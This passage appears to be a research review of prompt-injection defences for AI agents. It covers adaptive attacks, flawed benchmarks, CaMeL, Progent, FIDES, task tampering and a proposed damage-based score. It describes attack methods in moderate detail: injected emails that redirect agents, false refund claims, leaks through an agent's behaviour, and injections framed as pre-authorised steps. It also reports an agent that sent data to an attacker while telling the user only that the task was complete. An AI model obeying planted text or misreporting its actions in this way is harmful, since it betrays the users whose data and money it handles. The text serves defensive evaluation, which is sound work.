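People did even better than the automated search. In a selected group of test cases, at least one competitor succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. A failed automated search is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Because the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program, it doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

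The results don't rank the defences reliably, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. For most of the others, the attacker had to get an agent to carry out the attacker's goal in a subset of 80 AgentDojo cases. That subset left out banking, which the researchers considered less realistic for agents.

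The attackers also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. For example, the search program used against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They accept that filters can still stop some unsophisticated attacks.

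### When the test itself is broken

An adaptive attack can exploit the scoring program instead of the defence. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times because the target model was then likely to echo it, which earned a high score. The score showed only that language models tend to copy repeated text. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

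Mistakes in the test software can be harder to notice. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one prompt-injection benchmark and found four kinds of error:

- The software never delivered 39 of the 43 injections to the agent but still counted each as an attack.
- It recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, even if the agent was using it for the user's own task.
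- It blamed defences for failures that had other causes, such as a missing file or a model that couldn't use tools.
- It saved only the final percentages, so nobody could check the individual results.

Shaw measured the effect of the second error by scoring the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, and 1.2% when Shaw checked what the agent did with the tool. The first method therefore counted 53 runs as successes even though the attacker had achieved nothing.

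The largest correction was for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The original benchmark had reported an attack success rate of 62.8%, but in the corrected test the model followed none of the 43 injections, although it read 41 of them. The tests differed in their injections as well as their scoring, since the original mostly repeated one crude injection and the corrected test used 43 subtler ones. The original figure was clearly unreliable, but the model may still be vulnerable to cruder or better attacks. Even for attacks like the 43 tested, the true success rate could be as high as 7%.

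The corrected test was also too small to compare defences on a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Without a defence, one of the 43 attacks succeeded. One defence stopped it and two didn't, but Shaw rightly doesn't call the first one the best. In the successful attack, the agent sent data to the attacker and told the user only that the task was complete. An attack success rate would count this the same as a theft that the agent reported immediately, although the user could respond much faster to the reported theft.

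Shaw's correction for failures that a defence didn't cause is incomplete. GPT-5.6 Terra has a "false-rejection rate" of 7.7% with no defence at all, so the agent must have failed some tasks by itself. Adding a second AI model to judge its actions raised the rate to 11.5%, which means the judge caused about two extra failures in 52 tasks.

### What developers report

Developers' own figures are often hard to check. Shire and Kim note that the documentation for two widely available filters, from Protect AI and DeBERTa-PI, reports results on private test data. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's documentation for Grok 4 and a 2025 publication by Meta's Llama team among evaluations that reuse fixed sets of known attacks. A low attack success rate on such a test may mean only that the developer has dealt with those attacks.

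OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini with Instruction Hierarchy, a method that teaches a model to give some instructions priority over others. Jia and colleagues say that its evaluation used hand-written injections without specifying them. In their own test, an existing attack scored 0.68 on language tasks and 0.75 on multiple-choice questions. The model scored 0.71 and 0.73 when the user requested the same kinds of task, so it performed the attacker's tasks about as well as the user's. It might still have refused a more obviously harmful instruction.

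The reported success rate also depends on how many times each attack is tried, as the US AI Safety Institute found when it repeated its attacks. A developer who tries each attack only once may report a much lower rate than a persistent attacker would achieve.

### What attack success rate leaves out

Attack success rate is a closer measure of what an attacker can still do than detection accuracy is, because it measures whether attackers reach their goals while the defence is running. But it usually counts every goal equally. If attacks on one agent worked in every AgentDojo banking case and nowhere else, its attack success rate would be 23%, while an agent on which they worked in every workspace case and nowhere else would have a rate of 38%. The second rate is higher only because the workspace environment has more cases. Which agent is worse depends on how much money is in the account and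 what is in the emails.

The score can also leave out partial success. One travel goal in AgentDojo requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the attack success rate for that goal was 0%. An attacker who received the personal information would probably be satisfied even without the hotel booking.

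The score also depends on how much effort the evaluator allows the attacker. When Debenedetti and colleagues let the attacker choose the best of four wordings for each case, the success rate rose by about 10%. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo to compare 13 models at a setting where each model responds nearly the same way every time. That setting makes the comparison easier to repeat, but it removes most of the random variation that an attacker could exploit by trying again.

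Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack used 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. Against Meta SecAlign, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the search attack, which kept revising its injections, succeeded 96% of the time. Neither figure shows how quickly the attacker's chances improve between those two points, which a defender would need to know to assess an attacker with a limited number of attempts.

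## What can an injected instruction still do when the agent's actions are restricted?

A developer can assume that the model will sometimes follow injected text and limit what the agent can do next, rather than try to recognise the text. Several such designs stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. But an injected instruction can still make an agent misuse the actions it is allowed to take, for example by refunding the wrong amount or writing a false summary. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind and found that a defence that restricts tool calls lowered their success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%.

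### Writing the plan before reading the emails

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, separates planning from reading. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and email it to the company's accountant. CaMeL would handle the request in three steps:

1. A planning model sees the request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the file.
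2. An interpreter runs the program. If a step involves understanding untrusted text, a separate "quarantined" model does the reading.
3. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it, which CaMeL calls a capability. It checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

An attacker who writes every word of the supplier's email can't add a step to the program or change the recipient. They can still choose what the invoice says, including the bank account that the accountant should pay. If the program had to take the accountant's address from the supplier's email, the policy could block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

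The planning model has to write its program without seeing what the tools return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the model therefore needs a description of every tool's output format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include. Someone can write these descriptions once for each set of tools. A request such as "do whatever Alice's email asks" is harder to handle, because the right steps depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to see.

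### Changing the rules as the agent works

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence designed for requests like this. It checks every tool call against a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool with particular arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

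In their example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

| What the agent has just learned | What the rules then allow |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Searching for Alice's email |
| The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Also reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | The same, but with Slack messages only to "alice" |
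| A recent email contains an injection that asks the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider | No change |

The injection fails because no rule allows the agent to send email. An attacker who controls all the recent emails can still choose the text of the Slack message, since the rule doesn't restrict it. An attacker who controls Alice's email is more dangerous, because that email is supposed to add new permissions and a malicious request for a tool arrives the same way as a legitimate one.

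Progent therefore treats added permissions differently from removed ones. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, Progent applies new rules *P′* automatically only when:

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

A program that solves logical formulas checks this condition, so the language model can't override the result. Any other change requires approval from the user or from a setting that the user chose earlier. The agent's permissions can therefore never grow without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

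### Labelling untrusted data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps track of them as the agent uses the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a system called FIDES. An integrity label shows whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything the agent derives from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a summary of both.

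A policy then uses the labels to decide which tool calls to allow. For example, it can require that untrusted text influenced neither the decision to send a message nor the choice of recipient. This policy would stop an ordinary agent from sending messages once it had read one untrusted email, because everything it decided after that would be untrusted too. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted text into a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name.

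Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the top three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. FIDES stores the emails in a variable, has an isolated model summarise them, stores the summary in another variable, and sends it to the colleague. An attacker who wrote all three emails can't change the recipient or make the agent use another tool, but can make the summary empty or false.

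Other tasks require a decision based on untrusted text. If the user wants a calendar event whenever an email asks for a meeting, the isolated model can return a yes-or-no answer to the main model. This limits the attacker's influence on the decision to one bit. But after a "yes", the isolated model also extracts the date, time and participants, which go straight into the event, so the attacker can choose all the details of a false meeting. The one-bit limit also applies to each answer separately, so 20 such answers could give the attacker a choice of more than a million combinations.

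### Taking away one of three powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to at most two of three powers in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. Developers can apply this rule with ordinary access controls. An agent that needs all three powers should run under human supervision or another reliable check.

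Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. Each way of following the rule leaves the attacker something different:

| Power removed | How the assistant then works | What the attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only emails from trusted senders | Taking over a trusted sender's account |
| Private data | It works in a test environment without the real inbox | Making it send spam |
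| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Misleading those recipients, or getting a careless user to approve a bad draft |

Meta says an injection would have no meaningful impact on an assistant without private data. That is true of the user's secrets, but the assistant could still send spam to strangers. Meta reports no tests of the rule, so the case for it depends on whether developers can separate the three powers in practice.

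### What the proofs and tests cover

The other designs have test results, mostly on AgentDojo. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for CaMeL. The table also includes AgentArmor, from *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). AgentArmor turns a record of the agent's steps into a graph of what influenced each action and checks security labels on the graph. ASB is Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks on agents.

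| Defence and test | Successful attacks | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | None within its threat model | 77%, compared with 84% undefended |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | 3.9%, down from 70.3% | About the same |
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 0, down from 152 | 50%, down from 84% |
| AgentArmor, AgentDojo | 3% | About 1% lower |

The FIDES utility figures are averages over the four environments, measured with no attacks. The rows come from different models and versions of the tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

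Progent's proof shows that permissions can't grow without approval, but in the main tests Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore measures how well a language model chose the rules, rather than the proven guarantee. The rate was 2.5% when the first set of rules stayed fixed for the whole task, and 0% when a careful person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of the changes needed that person's approval. The researchers also left out two AgentDojo attacks. Both make an agent prefer one legitimate hotel to another, which Progent isn't designed to stop.

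Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's method of tracking labels provides explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect of the steps an agent took, and let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be two sets of stored data that look the same to an outsider because they differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy means that they still look the same after those steps:

$$d_1=_{L}d_2\;\Rightarrow\;g(d_1)=_{L}g(d_2)$$

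The agent therefore can't copy a secret anywhere an outsider can read it. But the proof takes the steps as given, so it doesn't cover what an outsider might learn from the agent's choice of steps. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct.

The FIDES test used unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, and nobody running a real agent has a list of the fields attackers will use. The zero in the table also depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successes with the policies on, but the researchers excluded them after inspecting them by hand. Across all their tests, they excluded attacks that AgentDojo had misjudged, but also actions that the policy allowed and attacks that only changed text. The result is good evidence that FIDES enforces its policy, but it doesn't show that the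 policy prevents all harm.

### Doing harm with permitted actions

An attacker who imitates a normal program looks for a way to reach a goal using only permitted system calls. Zhang and colleagues tested the equivalent for agents, which they call task tampering. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute about a damaged item and says that the platform's order record determines the refund. The authorised refund in that record is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a claim for $1,074.99, based on an invented policy of adding $175 for repairs.

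The agent's task already requires it to read the buyer's evidence and pay a refund, so the attack needs no unusual tool. If the attack works, the buyer gains $175. Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases like this, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace, and ran them on five models. The user's request always made clear which source should settle the question, so the agent had the information it needed to resist the attack.

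The attacks are also hard to recognise as injections. A defence that detects and removes injected text reduced the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue. The rate was still 12.1% for attacks that made false claims about the current situation, such as "The authorized refund total is $1,074.99".

Tracking where data came from can help. A rule that the refund amount must come from the order record would stop the buyer's attack, however persuasive the evidence was, if somebody thought to write the rule. But in 38 of the 90 cases, the harm is in free text, such as the body of an email. The agent may need to use the attacker's text in what it writes, and a rule about where that text came from can't separate a fair account of it from a misleading one.

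Misleading text can also harm users, because restricting an agent's tools doesn't restrict what its user can do. An assistant that can't make payments can still tell its user that an invoice is overdue and give the attacker's account number, and the user may then pay. CaMeL and Progent explicitly exclude attacks that work only through the agent's text.

Approval requests have a similar weakness. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause "confirmation fatigue", and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. If a user approves nine out of ten requests without reading them, an attack that only needs approval will usually succeed. Progent still did well in tests that approved everything automatically, but only because the language model rarely proposed the permissions attackers needed.

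An agent's behaviour can also reveal secrets. Suppose an agent visits a public web page only if a confidential sales figure is above a million. The page's owner learns something about the figure from the visit, even though the agent sent no confidential data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind, one of which involves an error that the attacker triggers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, in which errors can change what a program does next, and suggests using a language designed for security instead.

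Each leak may reveal only one bit, but an attacker may be able to repeat it. Completely preventing such leaks would, according to Costa and colleagues, essentially stop an agent from doing anything visible to outsiders after it reads confidential data, and few users would accept that restriction.

### Attacking the restrictions themselves

Narisetty and colleagues call these defences out-of-band because they operate outside the model. They argue that most of the evidence comes from fixed attacks, which also made many earlier defences look strong until Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks. In their abstract, Narisetty and colleagues apply this claim to every out-of-band defence, which goes too far. As they acknowledge in the paper, Shi and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks on Progent and found only small increases in the success rate.

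Their proposed protocol assumes an attacker who knows the policy. The attacker should try to:

- optimise the injected text against the defence in use
- forge the apparent origin of data
- persuade the user to approve harmful actions
- look for information leaks in the agent's behaviour.

The evaluator reports attack success, utility, how often the agent asks for approval, and the cost of running the defence.

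The first run covered only a small part of this. The researchers tested Progent with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, and repeated the test three times. They wrote one adaptive attack by hand. It presented the attacker's goal as a routine step that the user had already authorised, in the hope that the model writing the rules would allow it. These are the attack success rates:

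| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks. The adaptive attack succeeded less often on average, but the researchers suggest that its gentle wording made the agent less likely to follow it, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the model ignored those injections even without a defence.

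In banking, the adaptive attack worked about twice as often as the standard one. The rise of 1.8 percentage points is larger than either reported standard deviation (0.7 and 1.3), although the paper describes it as within one standard deviation. With AgentDojo's nine banking goals, the rates correspond to about 4 and 8 successes in 216 attempts, too few to establish whether the adaptive attack is better. An attacker who used the better attack in each environment would have an average success rate of 4.8%.

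Progent also had larger drawbacks here than in its developers' tests. Utility under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. One possible reason is that the small model also wrote the rules, whereas Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this approach, and their paper isn't peer-reviewed. They say they tested neither an optimised attack with access to the model's weights nor one that, like the refund attack, uses only permitted actions.

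Progent also did well in a larger test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise injections repeatedly, based only on which versions had worked, and tested ten defences on five models. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but the revised injections got past all of them except Progent. One of the other four, the PIGuard filter, went from blocking every attack to letting 28% succeed. However, the attacker didn't know which defence was running, so this was an easier test than the one Narisetty and colleagues propose.

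Results from one kind of agent may not apply to another. *INFUSE* (2026) tested adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on agents that type operating system commands. Neither measurably improved security, although the CaMeL version only checked commands and was not the full system. A likely difficulty is that one command-line tool can do almost anything, so a rule that permits the tool restricts the agent very little unless it also limits the tool's arguments very precisely.

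### A dependable limit, or too high a price?

Supporters of these designs argue that only a limit outside the model is reliable. Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each database query before adding the user's text, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. A rule that blocks all outgoing email likewise works however many times an attacker tries, but training a model to resist injections offers no such fixed limit. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic figures in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

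Critics reply that the limits get in the way of useful work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested agents on more open-ended tasks, some of which include helpful instructions from other people, and nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on earlier tests struggled. Ma and colleagues also conclude that most existing defences are either insecure or make the agent considerably less useful. Attacks in their test worked much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the text said. This is a serious problem for a general assistant, because people delegate tasks to avoid spelling out every step.

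Better models may recover some of the lost utility. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many of its failures in banking were by design, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. A better model can't complete those tasks unless the policy changes.

The rules are also hard to write correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, that writing them by hand is error-prone, and that malicious text might lead the update process to relax them. Narisetty and colleagues note a similar problem with labels: in the deployed form of FIDES, data with a missing label counts as trusted, so one forgotten label could let an attacker's text through.

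The supporters have the stronger case when an agent's job is narrow. A company can list the few tools that a refund agent needs, require each amount to come from the order record, and set a maximum payment. It would struggle to write such rules for an assistant that handles anything its staff might receive by email. For that assistant, removing access to payments or private files may be more dependable than predicting every legitimate use of them.

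## How could a residual-capability score for prompt-injection defences be built?

An evaluator could score prompt-injection defences by how many records or how much money an attacker can still take, instead of by attack success rate. Most of the parts needed for such a score already exist.

### The closest published scores

A limited search of research preprints found no score that measures, in a real unit, the most an adaptive attacker can still gain from an agent with a given prompt-injection defence. Several papers come close.

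*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades each test run by the worst thing the agent did, on a seven-level scale from no harm (L0) to a chain of increasingly harmful actions (L6). Permanently deleting the user's file is L3, sending something to an outsider is L4, and giving an outsider lasting access is L5. In one test, a defence that removed dangerous tools cut GPT-4o mini's attack success rate from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 defended runs, the agent couldn't send an email, so it sent a calendar invitation to the attacker's address instead. The benchmark's own check missed this because it looked only for an email.

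However, the scale has no unit, so an invitation that reveals nothing and an email with 5,000 customer records are both L4. Owiredu-Ashley also used a single fixed attack, so the grades show what that attack did, not the most an attacker could do. Some findings depend on very few runs. For example, the claim that another defence, spotlighting, made the worst outcomes more common is based on three runs out of 50 compared with one out of 50.

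Lu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, built attacks of up to five steps against 12 models. One of their scores, damage mitigation, measures how well a model limits the harm:

$$\text{damage mitigation}=100-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i$$

Here *n* is the number of attack chains, and *I<sub>i</sub>* is the average impact, from 0 to 100, of the steps that succeeded in chain *i*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 76.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash without its reasoning mode had the worst, 56.3. Seven of the 12 models scored between 56 and 62. One of them varied by three points when the researchers repeated the test, so the score can't reliably rank these seven.

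Damage mitigation separates minor breaches from serious ones, but it averages impact twice. If four steps have an impact of 10 and a fifth has an impact of 90, the chain scores 26, even though the attacker achieved an impact of 90. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to breach, but successful five-step attacks against it were more severe than those against any other model. The attacker in these tests also instructed the agent directly instead of planting text for it to read.

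The closest match to the general formula comes from research on agents with long-term memory. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, compare an agent that has a false entry in its memory with the same agent without one. If *L* is the share of a task's requirements that the agent fails to meet, the worst false entry in a set 𝒜 causes an extra loss of:

$$V=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{edited}}(a)-L_{\text{clean}}\right]$$

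This is a worst case over a stated attack space, but it treats all of a task's requirements as equally important, and Zou and colleagues use it to choose attacks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) converts records of what agents did into dollar losses that an insurer could price, though it tests the method only on synthetic customers.

The score described in the rest of this section is a new, untested proposal that combines these parts with the methods for networks and industrial plants. The numbers for the email assistant below are invented.

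### Listing what an attacker could gain

A company can list its agent's tools, even though nobody can list everything an attacker might want. Owiredu-Ashley listed the 24 tools in AgentDojo's workspace environment. Fourteen of them only read data. For the other ten, a table records whether the effects are reversible, reach other people or give someone new access. An evaluator can also pair each kind of data the agent can read with each tool that could send it out. The calendar invitation would then be on the list before testing began.

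Take a company whose email assistant can look up customers, send messages, pay refunds, delete files and summarise emails for staff:

| What the assistant can do | Attacker's goal | Unit of payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Look up customers and send emails or invitations | Copy customer records | Records that reach the attacker |
| Pay refunds | Get a refund that isn't due | Money |
| Delete files | Destroy the company's work | Hours needed to redo it |
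| Summarise emails | Make staff act on a false claim | Money lost through their decisions |

The evaluator can measure the first payoff by filling a test account with fake customer records and counting how many reach the attacker's address. A program should do the counting where possible. In Owiredu-Ashley's study, the grades from three AI judges mostly matched those from a rule-based program, but all three judges graded every chain of escalating actions too low.

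Each goal should have its own score, and a company that combines these scores should publish its weights, such as a price per record. The levels L0 to L6 can't serve as weights, because L4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as L2.

Every payoff also needs a time limit. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) studies injections that an agent stores in its memory or its list of scheduled tasks, where they can keep doing harm after the attacker has gone. If a planted task sends out 10 new records a day, the attacker has 10 records after one day and 300 after 30. An evaluator who resets the agent after every test would miss most of this harm.

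### Fixing the attacker's knowledge and attempts

Published tests assume very different attackers. Ma and colleagues assume one who sees successful attempts but not failed ones. This attacker also plants a single injection that has to work across different users' requests.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence of the same name that adjusts a model's internal activity while the model reads tool results. The paper tests the defence against attackers with different levels of knowledge. The weakest attacker could only try injections and see the output. A stronger one rebuilt the defence from its published description, and the strongest had the exact adjustment. Scores at several levels of knowledge would show how much a defence depends on secrecy. The main score should come from tests against an attacker who knows the defence, because its details may leak.

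The number of attempts needs more care than it usually gets. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports Success@N, the share of cases in which at least one of *N* separate attempts works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) divides the successes in a public competition by the total number of chats. This gives the average success rate per attempt across all competitors, which is a poor guide to what the best attacker can do.

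Neither figure separates practice from live attempts. An attacker with a copy of the agent can practise thousands of times without setting off an alarm at the company, and only the emails that reach the company are live attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 browser tasks. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any of the seven agents. After revision, attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five. An attacker who made these attempts in practice could then send the company one injection that had already worked, whereas live attempts might have given the company up to 63 failed attacks to notice before one succeeded.

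### Two defences for one email assistant

Suppose the assistant has access to 5,000 customer records, and an attacker can send it 50 injected emails. Defence A is a filter that flags 98% of injected emails, but each one it misses makes the assistant send the attacker all 5,000 records. Defence B flags nothing, and the assistant obeys 60% of the injections, but the defence limits the assistant's tools to sending 10 records in total outside the company.

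Assume that attempts are independent. If *n* is the number of emails, *d* is A's detection rate, *q* is the chance that the assistant obeys under B, and *c* is B's limit, the expected losses are:

$$R_A=5{,}000\,(1-d^{\,n}),\qquad R_B=c\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^{n}\bigr)$$

The chance that A misses at least one of the 50 emails is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 0.64, so the expected loss is about 3,200 records. B almost certainly loses 10 records and can't lose more.

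This calculation assumes that the company deletes each flagged email and does nothing else. If the first alarm also blocks the sender, the attacker gets the records only when A misses the very first email. The expected loss falls to 100 records. An attacker with ten addresses would get ten such chances:

| Attack and response | Expected loss with A | Expected loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| One email | 100 | 6 |
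| 50 emails, company deletes flagged emails | 3,179 | 10 |
| 50 emails, first alarm blocks the sender | 100 | 10 |
| The same, but the attacker has ten addresses | 915 | 10 |

B is better in every row, even though the attack success rate for a single email is 2% with A and 60% with B. A scale like DREAM's would rank the two correctly but hide the size of the difference. If the score were 100 minus the percentage of the 5,000 records lost to one email, A would score 98 and B would score 99.9, although A loses about 17 times as many records.

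A's figure is a lower bound on its loss, because its detection rate comes from tests. If adaptive attacks beat A 71% of the time, as they did the best filter that Nasr and colleagues tested, one email would expose an expected 3,550 records. Software outside the model enforces B's limit, so B's figure is an upper bound unless that software has a flaw. B's upper bound is below A's lower bound, so B is better for this goal even if neither figure is exact.

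### When the order changes

B's advantage disappears if A is accurate enough, if there is little to steal, or if B's limit is too generous. These are the points at which A becomes the better defence against 50 emails from one address, with everything else unchanged:

| What changes | If the company only deletes flagged emails | If the first alarm blocks the sender |
|---|---|---|
| A's detection rate | Above 99.996% | Above 99.8% |
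| Records the assistant can reach | Fewer than 16 | Fewer than 500 |
| B's total limit | Above about 3,200 records | Above 100 records |

The limit must also apply to the total number of records taken across all emails. If B allowed 10 records per email, the attacker could expect to get 300 different records from 50 emails. That is three times the loss with A when the first alarm blocks the sender.

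A different goal can also reverse the order. Suppose the attacker wants the assistant to tell staff that a supplier has a new bank account, and staff who read this have a 50% chance of paying a false invoice for $20,000. A limit on customer records does not stop this attack. One email would gain the attacker $200 on average against A and $6,000 against B. The company may therefore want both the filter and the limit, since they protect against different losses.

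### Matching the defences on legitimate work

So far the comparison has ignored how much the defences interfere with the company's legitimate work. Suppose the assistant also has to send 120 customer records to couriers during the test period. B's limit of 10 would stop more than nine-tenths of this work. If the company raises the limit to 120, an attacker could take all 120 records.

B would then look slightly worse than A with sender blocking, which has an expected loss of 100. But A's figure is only a lower bound, so the evaluator could no longer be sure which defence was better. Sender blocking could also cut off ten real customers if A raises a false alarm on 1% of 1,000 legitimate emails.

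The evaluator should therefore set a minimum amount of legitimate work before comparing losses, such as 95% of the tasks that the undefended assistant completes. Each defence's developers then adjust it to meet that minimum under the same limit on false alarms. For a company that can price lost work, the evaluator can also plot the attacker's gain against utility, as Urbina and colleagues plotted damage against the time between false alarms.

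Under Russinovich's rule, a defended model must not fail to act more often than the undefended model does when nobody is attacking it. A developer therefore can't claim an attack success rate of zero for a model that stops acting. The rule sets no ceiling for models that always acted before the defence was added, but Russinovich reports that the defence stopped them from acting at most 5.8% of the time.

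A score that ignores utility can favour defences that make a model much less useful. In Russinovich's comparison on the more capable models, the defences that let fewer attacks through than CounterSteer either lost 22% to 89% of their utility or required retraining the model. Russinovich developed CounterSteer, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

The evaluator should also report utility under attack, but papers define this differently:

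- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, count the attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task.
- AgentDojo also requires that the attack has no harmful side effects.
- *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives a case full marks if any attack reaches its goal while the agent still completes the user's task. It also gives full marks if every attack fails and the agent completes the task.

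A high value on the last measure can mean either that the agent is safe or that attackers often succeed without the user noticing, so evaluators need to state how they define the measure and report the attack success rate alongside it. Some tests report no utility figure, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises InjecAgent, another set of simulated attacks, for this omission.

A defence can damage an agent's work even when the agent completes the task. In *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model translating product reviews, one of which contains the words "Ignore the other reviews". A defended model may leave that sentence out and still produce a fluent translation. The researchers tested 48 combinations of models and defences on tasks where such omissions would show. SecAlign kept models from obeying injected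 text 99.3% of the time, but preserved only 71% to 74% of the injected content that the task needed. For DefensiveTokens, the figures were 97% to 98% and 43% to 46%. Such losses might be unacceptable to a translation service but matter little to a company whose agent handles payments. The minimum standard for legitimate work should therefore include tasks in which the agent has to handle text that looks like an instruction.

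### Searching for the most damaging attack

With the goals, the attacker and the minimum utility fixed, the evaluator can search for the attack with the highest expected payoff, which may not be the one that succeeds most often. Zou and colleagues chose false memory entries both ways and compared the results with random choice. Choosing by success raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points but raised the loss by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing by loss raised the loss by 0.100, nearly eight times as much.

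For each goal, the evaluator can start with known injections and keep revising those with the highest payoff, using both human testers and automated search. The evaluator then needs to test the most damaging attack again in new runs. Zou and colleagues can sometimes certify that the attack they chose is close to the worst, but only among the false entries they listed in advance, and a search over free text has no such list.

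The evaluator should also look for other routes to the same goal. If a defence blocks outgoing email, the evaluator should try invitations, shared files and anything else an outsider can see. Scoring by the number of records that reach the attacker makes this easier, because the score doesn't depend on the route.

### What transfers badly from intrusion detection

Collins and Reiter's intruders wanted either machines or a list of addresses, whereas a prompt-injection attacker can pursue any goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) shows how much the choice of goal affects the success rate. With three attempts per case, attacks with AgentDojo's usual goals succeeded at most 5.9% of the time against any of seven models. Attacks whose goals were close to the user's task but led to an incorrect result succeeded between 7.5% and 32.4% of the time.

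One workable approach is to test obedience and damage separately. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) uses harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request as the attacker's goals. This tests whether a model obeys planted text when it can't rely on recognising the request as harmful. An evaluator could measure obedience this way for each tool and multiply it by the most damage the tool can do. The result may be too high for requests the model would recognise as harmful, and too low if several harmless steps add up to an attack. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which can be carried out by listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

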